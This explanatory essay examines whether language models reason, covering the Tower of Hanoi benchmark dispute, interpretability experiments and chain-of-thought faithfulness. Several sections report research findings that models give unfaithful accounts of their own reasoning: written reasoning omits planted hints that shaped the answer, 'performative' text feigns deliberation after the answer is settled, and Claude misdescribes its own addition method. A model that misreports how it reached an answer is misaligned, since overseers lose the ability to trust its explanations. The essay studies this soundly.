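The best-known dispute over a failed test concerns the Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the rest on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

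In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, an experiment with this puzzle and three others. They gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 increasingly hard versions of each puzzle and used a simulator to check every move. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds of model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

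As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less working text, although they had plenty of tokens left. Stating the solution method in the prompt didn't help, even though the models then only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. Newspapers covered the paper widely, and some readers took it as proof that the models don't reason at all.

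Lawsen (2025) published the quickest reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. He argued that the models had run out of space rather than failed to reason. A 13-disk puzzle takes 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, but Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek only 64,000. No model could have passed that test, however well it reasoned. The revised version of Apple's paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

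But the limit can't explain why the models failed at eight disks. A complete answer takes about 2,550 tokens, 4 per cent of the allowance, and even 12 disks need only about 41,000. Lawsen's first version assumed that the models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have made the limit six or seven disks, close to where accuracy fell. Readers pointed out that the models didn't do this, and he corrected the calculation. He then suggested that models stop early by choice, since one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some short answers, but a model that stops to save space leaves a list that is correct as far as it goes. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error typically came around move 40 with eight disks, and within the first hundred or so moves with ten.

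Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the space explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the last answer had ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled with as few as four, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution.

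Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran too few trials to measure their accuracy reliably, and programs for this puzzle are so common that the models may have remembered one. Shojaee and colleagues object that using a program defeats the purpose of the test, like using software in an exam on integration by hand. The result still shows that the models could produce a correct general method, whether or not from memory, when they couldn't carry out all its steps in text. Whether failing to carry out the steps counts as failing to reason depends on whether reasoning includes the patience and accuracy to execute a method hundreds of times.

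### The boats that couldn't cross

Lawsen's criticism of another puzzle was decisive. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. Apple used a three-person boat for all the larger groups. Six or more pairs can't get across in such a boat, so Apple marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen adds that some models were penalised for recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he doesn't give an example.

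Apple's revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their main finding still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. That is a fair defence of the result for those models, but it does not apply to all reasoning models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs. The model also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four.

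The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because in a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everybody is over without separating anyone from his own agent. With 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but the solution is no harder to work out than with three. With four or five pairs and a boat for three, pairs have to split up, and the solver has to look several crossings ahead to avoid an illegal combination. Gemini was least successful on these puzzles, although it used the most tokens on them. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much thought a puzzle needs, as Lawsen had argued.

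### Why accuracy can fall so steeply

Many people took the steep fall in accuracy to show that the models had no real method. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) state the assumption behind this conclusion in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They expect a system that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually as problems grow, and one that matches patterns to fail suddenly.

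A small, constant error rate can also produce a sudden fall in success. Suppose a solver knows the method perfectly but gets about one move in 370 wrong, at random. It completes all 255 moves for eight disks half the time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time with nine disks and about 6 per cent of the time with ten.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation didn't fit real models well. They suggest that long lists of very similar tokens make attention slightly inaccurate, and that the inaccuracies tend to push in the same direction and build up. Nothing visible happens until they cross a threshold, when the model produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has one number for the rate of noise (*r*) and another for how many wrong tokens compete with the right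 one. When the second number is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. The table compares the two accounts, with the error rates chosen so that both give 50 per cent at eight disks. These are illustrations and not measurements.

| Disks | Moves | Independent slips | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 84% | over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% | 94% |
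| 8 | 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% | 4% |

In the last column, a solver that is almost perfect at six disks rarely succeeds at ten, even though its method hasn't changed. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts to three reasoning models. It usually fitted very well but failed completely on one task. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the models. A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, since other processes might produce a similar curve.

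Still, their account would explain Apple's finding that the models did no better when given the method. If the models already had it and made errors in carrying it out, supplying it again wouldn't help. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out one source of error, the randomness with which a program usually picks each token. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks and did slightly worse. But removing the randomness wouldn't eliminate the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise in the calculation before the program picks a token.

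Accumulated errors can't explain all the failures. A solver that made one error in every 370 moves would complete an 11-move river crossing 97 per cent of the time, yet most of the models Apple tested failed at it. They also failed at a 24-move checker-swapping puzzle. A person copying out a thousand moves would make mistakes too, but would probably notice when they tried to move a disk that was under another one. The models often settled on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of their tokens on it. The experiment is better evidence that these models checked their work badly than that they didn't know how to solve the puzzle.

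### Newer models fail later

The models Apple tested are now old. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a paper from later in 2025, measured how many simple steps a model could carry out when it didn't have to work out what to do. It reports that DeepSeek-V3, which produced no working text, failed within four steps. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100, and GPT-5 over 2,100. The task was different, but solving the Tower of Hanoi with 11 disks takes about as many steps as GPT-5 managed.

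Utsho and colleagues tested models on nine puzzles in 2026. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro over 70 per cent, well ahead of older models. Both still failed at the hardest levels of some puzzles, and nearly every model failed at even the easiest Sudoku level. Some of those failures may have had little to do with reasoning, because the checking program rejected any answer in the wrong format. Success at one puzzle also didn't predict success at another. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube, but it failed early on several other puzzles.

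*LongPuzzleBench* (September 2026) compares ten AI agents, including OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra, with one person at puzzles played on a screen. The agents did worse as the puzzles required longer sequences of moves. In a puzzle about sorting nuts onto bolts, Astra needed 65 changes to finish from a position where the person needed 431 and restarted 17 times. In a puzzle about unscrewing boards, the person completed all eight hard levels, and no agent completed more than four in a run. On one of these levels, the person failed, tried a different opening, and succeeded on the third attempt, while Astra repeated the same useless opening five times and succeeded on the eighth. One person can't represent people in general, but a single ranking of Astra and this person would clearly leave out a lot.

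### Following a thought through the network

Tests like these give only indirect evidence of how a model works. Researchers can also record every number in the network and change any of them, which gives them an advantage over animal psychologists. Asterisk describes an experiment in which researchers altered a few of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave consistent answers to differently worded questions and recommended the tower to tourists in Italy, but it didn't change where it placed the rest of Paris. In another experiment, researchers trained a model only on written records of moves in a board game. Its internal numbers encoded the state of the board, although it had never been shown a board.

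The most detailed studies come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that answered without a long chain of thought. Single units in a network are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's calculations with many more units, most of them inactive at any moment. Many of these units, called features, responded to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features had influenced which others on the way to an answer. Finally, they suppressed or replaced some of the features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as they expected.

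In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So it had used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas, which was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that ran at the same time.

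In another case, the researchers gave the model a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the new line, although the researchers had expected to show that it improvised until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", and when they inserted features for "green", it wrote one that led up to that word. The model still produced one token at a time, so next-token prediction doesn't rule out planning ahead.

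Its method of addition was less familiar. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the model had used. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add separately. This example doesn't show whether the longer working text of reasoning models is a more accurate account of what they do.

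These methods have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say they found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The second network reproduces the model's calculations imperfectly, and the tracing doesn't explain how attention determines which earlier tokens matter. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyse, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers can find a pattern in a network that looks meaningful but contributes little to what the network does. Replacing Texas with California is a valuable check on this, because the answer would have stayed the same if the Texas features had no effect.

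### What correct mathematics can establish

A high score on mathematical problems can be misleading evidence that a model thinks, even though mathematics seems to offer the strongest case because a proof is hard to fake. Shojaee and colleagues compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 versions of the AIME, a demanding American school competition. People had done better on the 2025 version, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse, possibly because more of the 2024 problems were in their training data.

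New problems avoid this difficulty, and the word "thinks" applies, in the performance sense, to a model that solves enough of them. But a correct proof doesn't show how the model found it. Even a correct sum reveals little about the method, as the addition example shows, and nobody has traced a research-level proof through a network in comparable detail.

### Which findings resemble human reasoning?

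The Dallas example is the closest match to human thinking. A person who doesn't remember the answer directly would also think of Texas first, and would answer "Sacramento" if she believed that Dallas was in California. Many poets also choose a rhyme before writing the line. People make mistakes in long, repetitive work too, although models seem to be worse at noticing them.

The addition method differs from the one people learn at school, but people estimate too, and combining an estimate with a last digit is sound if both parts work reliably. The behaviour in the unscrewing puzzle is more likely to reflect a real difference between models and people, because someone who has understood why an opening fails doesn't usually try it four more times. One level of one game is weak evidence, but if other experiments show the same thing, it will matter to anyone who expects an agent to learn from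 its mistakes.

Nobody can yet judge whether the steps inside a model are inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues, who believe that models could think only by association, can accept everything in the Dallas study. They can say that Dallas brings Texas to mind, and that Texas and the word "capital" together bring Austin to mind, without the model taking any step because the previous one supports it. The experiment shows that the Texas features helped cause the answer, which would also be true if the model were only associating.

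A harder case might show whether a model uses what it reads or only follows a strong association. Suppose a story puts Dallas in Oklahoma, and the model has to name the capital of the state Dallas is in. A strong association would still lead to Austin, while a model that uses the story should answer "Oklahoma City". A correct answer wouldn't be enough, since the story might just strengthen a different association. Researchers would have to vary the story, for instance by having an unreliable character make the claim, and check whether the features for Oklahoma affect the answer less when there is less reason to believe the claim.

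## Is the text that models write before answering a record of thought?

Reasoning models write out pages of steps before they answer. If that text accurately recorded how a model reached its answer, researchers might not need to trace features through the network. They could read the text to check whether the model took each step because the previous one supported it, which the Dallas experiment couldn't establish. Researchers call the text faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer. But text can help produce an answer without describing how the model got there, just as a knot in a handkerchief can remind someone to buy milk even though nothing about the knot refers to milk.

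### What a model gains by writing first

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model has to give the ball's final position after a list of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A model that has to answer immediately gets no more layers for a thousand swaps than for ten. If it can write before answering, it can record the ball's position after each swap and use that to work out the next one. Each token it writes gives it another pass through the layers and a place to store a result.

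Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied an idealised transformer, the network design behind most language models. They asked which yes-or-no problems it could solve with the best possible weights, and found that this depends on how many tokens it can write before answering, given an input of *n* tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | If *n* is 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
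|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. It can't follow the ball through lists of every length. |
| About log *n* | About 10 | At most the problems in L, which a computer can solve with very little memory. It still can't always tell whether a network of one-way flights connects two cities. |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the ball and cups. |
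| A power of *n*, such as *n*² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some power of *n*. |

The limits in the first two rows depend on conjectures that most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The general result, in which ⊆ means "is contained in" and *t*(*n*) is the number of intermediate tokens, is

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*).

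CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) tokens. TIME and SPACE are the sets that a Turing machine, Turing's abstract computer, can solve with about that many steps and about that much memory, respectively. The left-hand side therefore means that a transformer can do with *t*(*n*) tokens whatever a Turing machine can do in *t*(*n*) steps. In the proof, the transformer simulates the machine one step at a time, using the tokens to keep track of the machine's state and the contents of its memory tape. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a Turing machine could reproduce the transformer's work in roughly *t*(*n*)² + *n*² steps. If *t*(*n*) grows as a power of *n*, so does that number, which is why the last row of the table is exact.

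*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still put transformers without intermediate tokens inside TC⁰. These results concern what some set of weights could do, and training may never produce those weights. The proofs that intermediate tokens help also assume slightly unusual versions of attention and the step that rescales numbers between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

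The mathematics doesn't require the text to make sense to a reader. The model could write "dog" whenever the ball was under cup 3 and "Tuesday" whenever it was under cup 4, as long as it used the words consistently. Text can help even if it stores nothing. The July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. A dot is the same wherever the ball is, so it can't record the position, but the network still calculates something at each dot and can use the results later. Merrill, who also worked on that experiment, told the magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense".

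### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that many researchers have mistaken text that helps a model answer for an explanation of how it answers. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues that names like "thinking traces" are wishful, have little evidence behind them, give users false confidence and may send researchers after the wrong problems. Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in a 1976 paper, where he called program labels such as UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics" because programmers who use them assume what they still have to show.

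Developers usually reward only the final answer, so a faulty derivation that ends in the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. The text that models write before answering looks like a person's scratch work because the models learned from human writing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by rewarding its answers, the model mixed English and Chinese in this text. DeepSeek then trained it again on carefully chosen English examples. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this made the answers less accurate, and nobody measured any improvement in the validity of the steps.

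DeepSeek's paper on the resulting model, R1, highlighted a passage in which the model wrote "aha", apparently because it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person says "aha" after a change of mental state, whereas the model has no such state, and its next calculation differs only in having one more token to work on. This objection seems hasty, because the network's internal numbers may have changed a good deal over the tokens before "aha", and attention lets later calculations use those numbers. Researchers can measure whether they changed.

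Kambhampati and colleagues don't deny that intermediate tokens improve answers. They also accept that some of the text may mean what it appears to mean, but they think this could be an accident of the training data, so nobody should judge an answer by it. They exclude the commands that a model sends to other software, such as a request to run a program, because that software has to be able to process them.

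Their complaint about false confidence relies on an experiment by members of the same group. People who couldn't check an answer themselves saw it alone, with the intermediate tokens, or with a summary of those tokens. Those who saw the tokens or the summary were more likely to accept the answer, including when it was wrong.

### Correct paths through the wrong maze

It is hard to tell whether several pages of English are a valid derivation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to find a path from one cell to another in a 30 × 30 maze, a task in which software can check every step.

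A standard method called A* solves such mazes by keeping a list of cells to explore. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken from the start and an estimate of the number left, which is how many columns and rows away the goal is, ignoring walls. A cell six steps from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, gets 6 + 7 = 13. A* always explores the listed cell with the lowest total next. The researchers had it print a line whenever it listed or explored a cell. If the cell in the example is in column 5 and row 7, the line for listing it is "create 5 7 c6 c7". The complete printout is called a trace.

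They trained small models, with about 380 million weights, from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by its trace and the correct path. One model, trained on mazes without loops, solved 79.9 per cent of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7 per cent of its correct paths came after a valid trace. Another, trained on mazes that could contain loops, solved 56.2 per cent, and 81.1 per cent of its correct paths came after a valid trace. They tested a third model, trained on fewer mazes, on some that needed longer traces than any it had seen. It solved only 16.2 per cent of the hardest of these, and barely half of its correct paths on them came after a valid trace.

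These figures don't show that the models ignored their traces. A single mistake makes a trace invalid, and a trace of thousands of tokens can contain many. Someone who writes a wrong number in a long calculation, notices, and continues with the right one also leaves an invalid record. A more telling result is that in about 8 per cent of the first model's responses, the trace followed all the rules of A* but led to a different path from the one the model gave as its answer.

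The researchers then shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze came with a valid trace for some other maze, followed by its own correct path. A model trained on this data learns to write out a search of the wrong maze before it answers. This didn't ruin the small models' results, though it should have if models benefit from intermediate tokens because the tokens describe steps towards the answer. The researchers later repeated the experiment on 50,000 mazes with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. The table shows how often each model found a correct path.

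| Training data | Small model, familiar kind of maze | Small model, mazes with long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar kind of maze | Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces and paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Training the small model on swapped traces, which came from the wrong mazes, helped about as much as training it on correct ones. In the version with looped mazes, swapped traces helped far more, giving 89.1 per cent accuracy on familiar mazes compared with 56.2 per cent for correct traces. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for the maze they were given.

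Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that models need a consistent pattern to fit, whatever it means, because accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped them all. Alternatively, a wrong trace may work like the string of dots, by giving the network more positions at which to calculate. Either way, a correct answer can follow text that looks like a careful search but has nothing to do with the problem.

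Training with rewards for correct answers raised the accuracy of the looped-maze model trained on correct traces from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the proportion of correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. This matches Kambhampati's general point that developers get what they reward.

The length of the text was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem. On familiar mazes, the model trained without loops usually wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps, but on unfamiliar ones the connection disappeared. A person would find a grid without a maze trivial, but the model solved only five out of 100 and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues mention cognitive scientists who compared the amount of text that reasoning models write with the effort people need, but critics replied that a correlation doesn't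 show that models and people reason alike.

### Do small models stand for large ones?

One objection to the maze experiments is that we may learn little from a small model trained only on mazes about one trained on trillions of tokens of human writing. Words like "therefore" and "however" already have uses in human writing that a large model may rely on, whereas in the maze models' training "create" and "close" had no use outside the traces.

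The results for Qwen3-8B support this reply more than Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge. They describe these results as largely consistent with those for small models, because training on swapped traces made Qwen much better than it had been before any maze training. But training on paths alone also made it much better, and worked slightly better than swapped traces on most kinds of maze. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces brought accuracy to 99.3 per cent, more than 20 points above either alternative, and every correct path followed a valid trace. The content of the traces evidently mattered there. On one kind of cave-like maze, though, Qwen did best when trained on paths alone.

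Kambhampati and colleagues cite other evidence from pretrained models. In one experiment, their group trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions by first answering smaller questions with checkable answers. Models trained on incorrect intermediate steps with correct final answers did better than those trained on correct steps. Other researchers trained a model on mathematical derivations full of wrong operations, and it still improved. So the effect isn't limited to mazes, though it doesn't appear in every large model or task.

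Commercial models are harder to study because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the raw intermediate tokens of their main products. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought behind its model's solution to a famous geometry problem in May 2026, and that the model "is reasoning like a human would". The magazine points out that OpenAI had actually released a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can check the mathematics in that summary, but they can't tell what the model originally wrote or whether it used that text to reach its solution.

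### Explanations that leave out the hint

Studies of faithfulness test the narrower question of whether a large model's text mentions what influenced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in the questions they gave to reasoning models. If a model answers B to a multiple-choice question but switches to C when the question contains a hint that C is right, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. The models' explanations often left out the hints. Kambhampati and colleagues think the surprise at this result shows how readily people had assumed that the text explains the answer.

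The omission shows that the text is incomplete, but the steps in it may still have contributed to the answer. A student who sees a neighbour's answer may then find a sound derivation of it, and might have rejected the answer if she hadn't found one. Her written work would still mislead a teacher who wanted to know how she had thought of the answer.

Planted hints are also rather artificial, and some researchers have looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and change their reasoning to defend it. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. It might give a plausible argument each time, but at least one of those arguments can't be what determined its answer.

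Another method is to alter the text. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the research, describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the text short, added mistakes, or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after researchers insert a mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. The review also describes a comparison, limited to one type of hint and one set of questions, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* likewise found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not completely faithful.

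### When the answer comes before the reasoning

By 2026, researchers could say more about when the text is likely to mislead. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. They stopped each model at different points in its text and tried to find out which answer it was going to give, both by training a small program to predict the answer from the network's internal numbers and by making the model answer immediately. They also used another language model to check whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

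On fairly easy questions that mostly tested knowledge, the first two methods revealed the final answer almost from the start, while the model kept writing as if the question were open. On graduate-level science questions, signs of an answer usually emerged gradually, inside the model and in its text together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the internal and written signs became clear was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text was a less reliable guide even on hard questions.

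Boppana and colleagues call the text on easy questions "performative", meaning that it looks like deliberation after the model has settled on an answer. That may be too harsh, because a person who knows at once that the answer is B may still go through A, C and D in case she has overlooked something, without pretending. But the text is misleading if it presents the answer as still undecided. Stopping the model early saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on easy questions, and only about 30 per cent on hard ones, without much loss of accuracy. This suggests that the extra checking on easy questions rarely changed the answer.

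They also found that sudden realisations, such as "aha", and changes of direction in the text occurred almost only in responses where the internal signs of an answer also shifted sharply. This is evidence that such words aren't mere imitation, although the researchers couldn't consistently match a particular "aha" to a shift at the same moment. The word may be a fair sign that the model was uncertain about the question without reliably showing when it changed course.

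### Deleting half the steps

Zhao and colleagues measured how much individual steps matter. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in a step and recorded how much this changed the model's confidence in its original answer. They did so once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and once with the earlier steps altered as well, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without them. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

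score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 92 to 90 per cent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40 to 10 per cent when they aren't. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by an average of half a percentage point or less.

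The current version of the study includes models from 2026. Nearly 60 per cent of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for a set of competition problems were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps looked like careful checks. In one example, the researchers altered numbers earlier in the text. The model's check was correct, but the model ignored it and gave a wrong answer. Changing the network's internal numbers at such a step sometimes made a model use what it had written.

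Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps. Quanta Magazine reported this result and concluded that the text isn't necessarily meaningful or "causal to a model's … reasoning". But accuracy fell quickly when the researchers deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. The experiment therefore shows that models write many steps they don't use, along with some they need. Even a low score doesn't prove that a step went unused, because a model that notices an altered number and ignores it produces the same score as one that never used the number.

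Text can fail in several ways as a report of how a model reached its answer and still be useful or correct. The swapped traces helped the small maze models even though they described a different maze from the one being solved. A decorative step can be a true statement about the problem that has no effect on the answer. A model that leaves out a hint may still have used every step it wrote down. Claude's account of carrying the one correctly explains how to add, but it doesn't describe the method Claude used.

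Kambhampati hypothesizes that models find answers by "approximate retrieval", something between looking up a memory and reasoning. He compares intermediate tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory. The words needn't describe anything, as long as they bring the right answer to mind. This hypothesis fits the dots and the swapped traces well, but it fits less well with Qwen's results on mazes with long corridors and with the ball and cups, where a model that writes down each position is using the text to carry a calculation forward.

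### People can't always say how they think either

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in "Telling More Than We Can Know" that people are often wrong about what influenced their own judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a blog post about Kambhampati's paper, describes such explanations as plausible stories that people mistake for observations of their own minds.

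Defenders of the word "thinks" can point out that the shoppers resemble models that follow a planted hint and don't mention it, and nobody concludes that the shoppers weren't thinking. So an inaccurate explanation isn't evidence that a model doesn't think. But it would be just as odd to treat the shoppers' explanations as proof that they were thinking, since the explanations got the cause wrong. Anyone who cites a model's text as proof that it reasons can't then excuse the text's mistakes by saying that people's explanations are also unreliable.

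The comparison is also inexact, because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its intermediate tokens before the answer and uses at least some of them to produce it. Kambhampati and colleagues make this distinction, and cite Nisbett and Wilson only on explanations that come afterwards.

Written arithmetic is a closer human parallel. Someone who multiplies 347 by 28 on paper writes down 2,776 and 6,940, then adds them to get 9,716. These figures are part of her calculation and also a fairly accurate record of it. If she miscopies one, her answer will probably be wrong. The small maze models learned to do the equivalent of writing out the working for a different sum and then giving the right answer, which would make a teacher suspicious if a pupil did it. People are often wrong about their own minds, but that doesn't make the models' behaviour humanlike.

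Nisbett and Wilson's work therefore helps defend the claim that a model may think, but it weakens the case for calling the text "thinking", whether a person or a model wrote it. A shopper's remarks about stockings are an explanation, and the figures someone writes down during a calculation are working. "Working" also suits the parts of a model's text that it uses to reach an answer. The summaries that products show under the heading "thinking" are one step further from what went on in the network, because they describe the working, which may itself not describe what went on there.

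## Does mental vocabulary change what the public believes about AI?

Critics believe that using labels such as "thinking" leads people to expect too much of AI, trust it too readily, and blame the software for what its makers did. Several research groups have tested these claims. People do see minds in machines, but the experiments give little evidence that a writer's choice of verb is the reason.

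### Seeing a mind in a machine

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet when she tried the program she asked him to leave the room. Psychologists now call it the "ELIZA effect" when people read more understanding into a program than its workings justify. Cappelen and Dever think it matters that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but not with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance could simply strengthen the illusion. Users are less likely to notice what a program lacks when it makes fewer revealing mistakes.

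In 2000, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary desktop computers. In one, people who had taken a lesson on a computer rated its teaching more favourably when they entered the rating on that computer than when they used another one. They knew that it was a machine and denied being polite to it. People can treat a computer as they would treat a person without believing that it has a mind.

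People can attribute intentions to objects even when no mental vocabulary prompts them to. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and a circle move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. One proposed explanation for this tendency is that mistaking a bush for a predator once did little harm, whereas failing to recognize a predator could be fatal.

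Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphize things because they know so much about people that this knowledge comes to mind easily, because they want to explain and predict what happens around them, and because they want company. Their theory implies that a lonely person will see more of a mind in a chatbot, and that an engineer who can predict the software without thinking of it as a person will see less.

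Psychologists distinguish between attributing agency, such as planning and self-control, and attributing experience, such as pain or pleasure. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) cites recent studies suggesting that users attribute mental states to language models, including some that involve experience. But such studies can't by themselves show where these beliefs came from. A user who says that a chatbot understands her may have got the idea from a headline or from a long conversation with it, and she may mean only that it gives relevant answers.

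### Descriptions of a system and the system's own manner

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes anthropomorphization by design, which means making a machine act like a person, from anthropomorphization by description, which means using human terms for a machine. A company does the first when it gives a chatbot a name and a warm voice and has it write "I feel", and a journalist does the second by writing that the chatbot "decided" something. People often cite evidence about machines that act like people as if it were evidence about the words writers use.

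There is good evidence that a machine's design affects how people respond to it. Waytz and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car that had a human name and voice. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports that people trusted the car more when it was more human-like. Inie and colleagues describe another experiment, in which children aged seven to nine tended to copy robots that unanimously gave the wrong answer to a simple visual task.

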